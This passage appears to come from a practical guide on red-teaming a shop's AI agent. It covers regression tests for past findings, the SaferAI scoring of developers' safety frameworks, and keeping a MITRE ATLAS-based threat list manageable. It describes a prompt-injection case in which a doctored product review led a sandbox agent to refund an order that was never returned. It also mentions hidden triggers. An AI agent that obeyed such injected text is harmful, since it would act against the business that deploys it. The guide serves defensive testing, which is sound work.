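The new attack in this example changes what the shop tests but not its coverage figure, because it belongs in a cell the shop had already marked as tested. The owner should therefore record the attacks tried in each cell as well as the number of cells tested.

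MITRE's emphasis on chokepoints also helps when time is limited. If several attacks depend on reaching the control page, one test of access to that page is a better use of a day than separate tests of everything an attacker might do afterwards.

### Turning an old finding into a repeated test

A fixed flaw can return when the AI company updates its model or an engineer rewrites the system prompt. Software teams guard against this with regression tests, which recreate the conditions of an old failure after each change to check that it hasn't come back. The same approach works for an AI agent, with some adjustments.

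Suppose a doctored product review caused the sandbox agent to refund an order that nobody had returned, and the shop then made the refund tool check the warehouse's records. The testers should save the review, the order, the agent's settings and the exact action that counted as a failure. They should then run the attack against a copy with the old settings to confirm that it still works there, because a test that can't reproduce the original failure would also pass if the flaw came back.

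One run may not be enough. If the original attack worked in 10% of attempts, the shop would need 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). At 20 seconds each, the runs would take about ten minutes, so a computer could do them before every release.

The testers should also vary the attack, because a fix might block the exact wording of the review but not the same instruction in other words. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording specific attacks under the general class of weakness they exploit, such as prompt injection. They borrow this from ordinary security, which has one catalogue for types of weakness and another for individual flaws. They also point out that many well-known AI weaknesses have no complete fix. For these, the shop can close a specific finding but should keep the class open and test a few new variations each quarter.

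Some findings don't suit automatic repetition. If participants in a discussion exercise were confused about who could switch off the agent, the organization might hold a short drill twice a year. If testers found that any employee could edit the refund policy, a program could check the list of permitted editors every night.

### Feedback in developers' safety frameworks

The shop can't update the AI company's threat model, so it has an interest in whether the company does. The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most serious risks from their models. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

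| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score (Cohere) | 8% |
| Score for a company that adopted the best practice found on every criterion | 54% |
| Median for identifying risks | 16% |

Identifying risks includes classifying known ones, using open-ended red-teaming to look for unknown ones, and modelling how a risk would lead to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on risk categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking, and did not define a process for detecting new threats.

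The headline results have no separate figure for feeding red-team findings into risk models. But the near-zero scores for open-ended red-teaming suggest that companies make little commitment to producing findings that could change their lists of risks in the first place. Weak accountability for risk may make this worse. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

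The scores describe what companies promised in public, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Companies may also have legal reasons to be vague, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The assessment is a year old, so some companies may have since revised their frameworks.

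Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a change log. The shop could ask its AI company for such a log and for one recent example of a red-team finding that led to a new entry in the threat model. The example would be better evidence than a general assurance that the company learns from its tests.

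### Keeping the list short enough to use

A reasonable objection to constant updating is that it produces a list nobody has time to use. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 version of ATLAS, up from the 66 MITRE listed in September 2025. At half a day each, the shop would need about 50 days to cover them, but its whole budget is 30 days. A long checklist can also encourage shallow tests, since it gives testers a reason to rush through each item.

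The shop can avoid much of this problem by keeping its record of threats separate from its schedule of tests. Adding a threat to the record takes a few minutes, whereas testing it may take days. Many catalogue entries need no test. The first technique in ATLAS, for example, is searching public technical documents to learn how a company uses AI, which the shop can't prevent by testing its agent. The owner can hide techniques that don't apply to agents and sort the rest by evidence grade.

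Old entries also need to come off the schedule. ATT&CK shows how to do this without losing information. In its April 2026 release, MITRE withdrew the technique Impair Defenses, merged it and two of its subdivisions into a new technique, and renumbered the remaining subdivisions. It also published a file that matches the old entries to the new ones (Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*). Retirement isn't always permanent. In October, MITRE restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, nine versions earlier.

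The shop could retire a threat when it removes the affected component, or merge two entries when the same test covers both. Each retired entry should keep its number and record the date, the reason and a condition for bringing it back. For example, an entry might read, "Retired in December 2026 because the courier no longer runs an agent. Restore if we connect to another delivery company's agent." A clean test result is a weaker reason to retire a threat, so the shop could keep that test but run it yearly instead of quarterly.

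Sorting threats by evidence favours attacks that somebody has already seen. The shop should therefore reserve a few of its 30 days for serious threats with little evidence, such as hidden triggers, and test different threats on those days each year.
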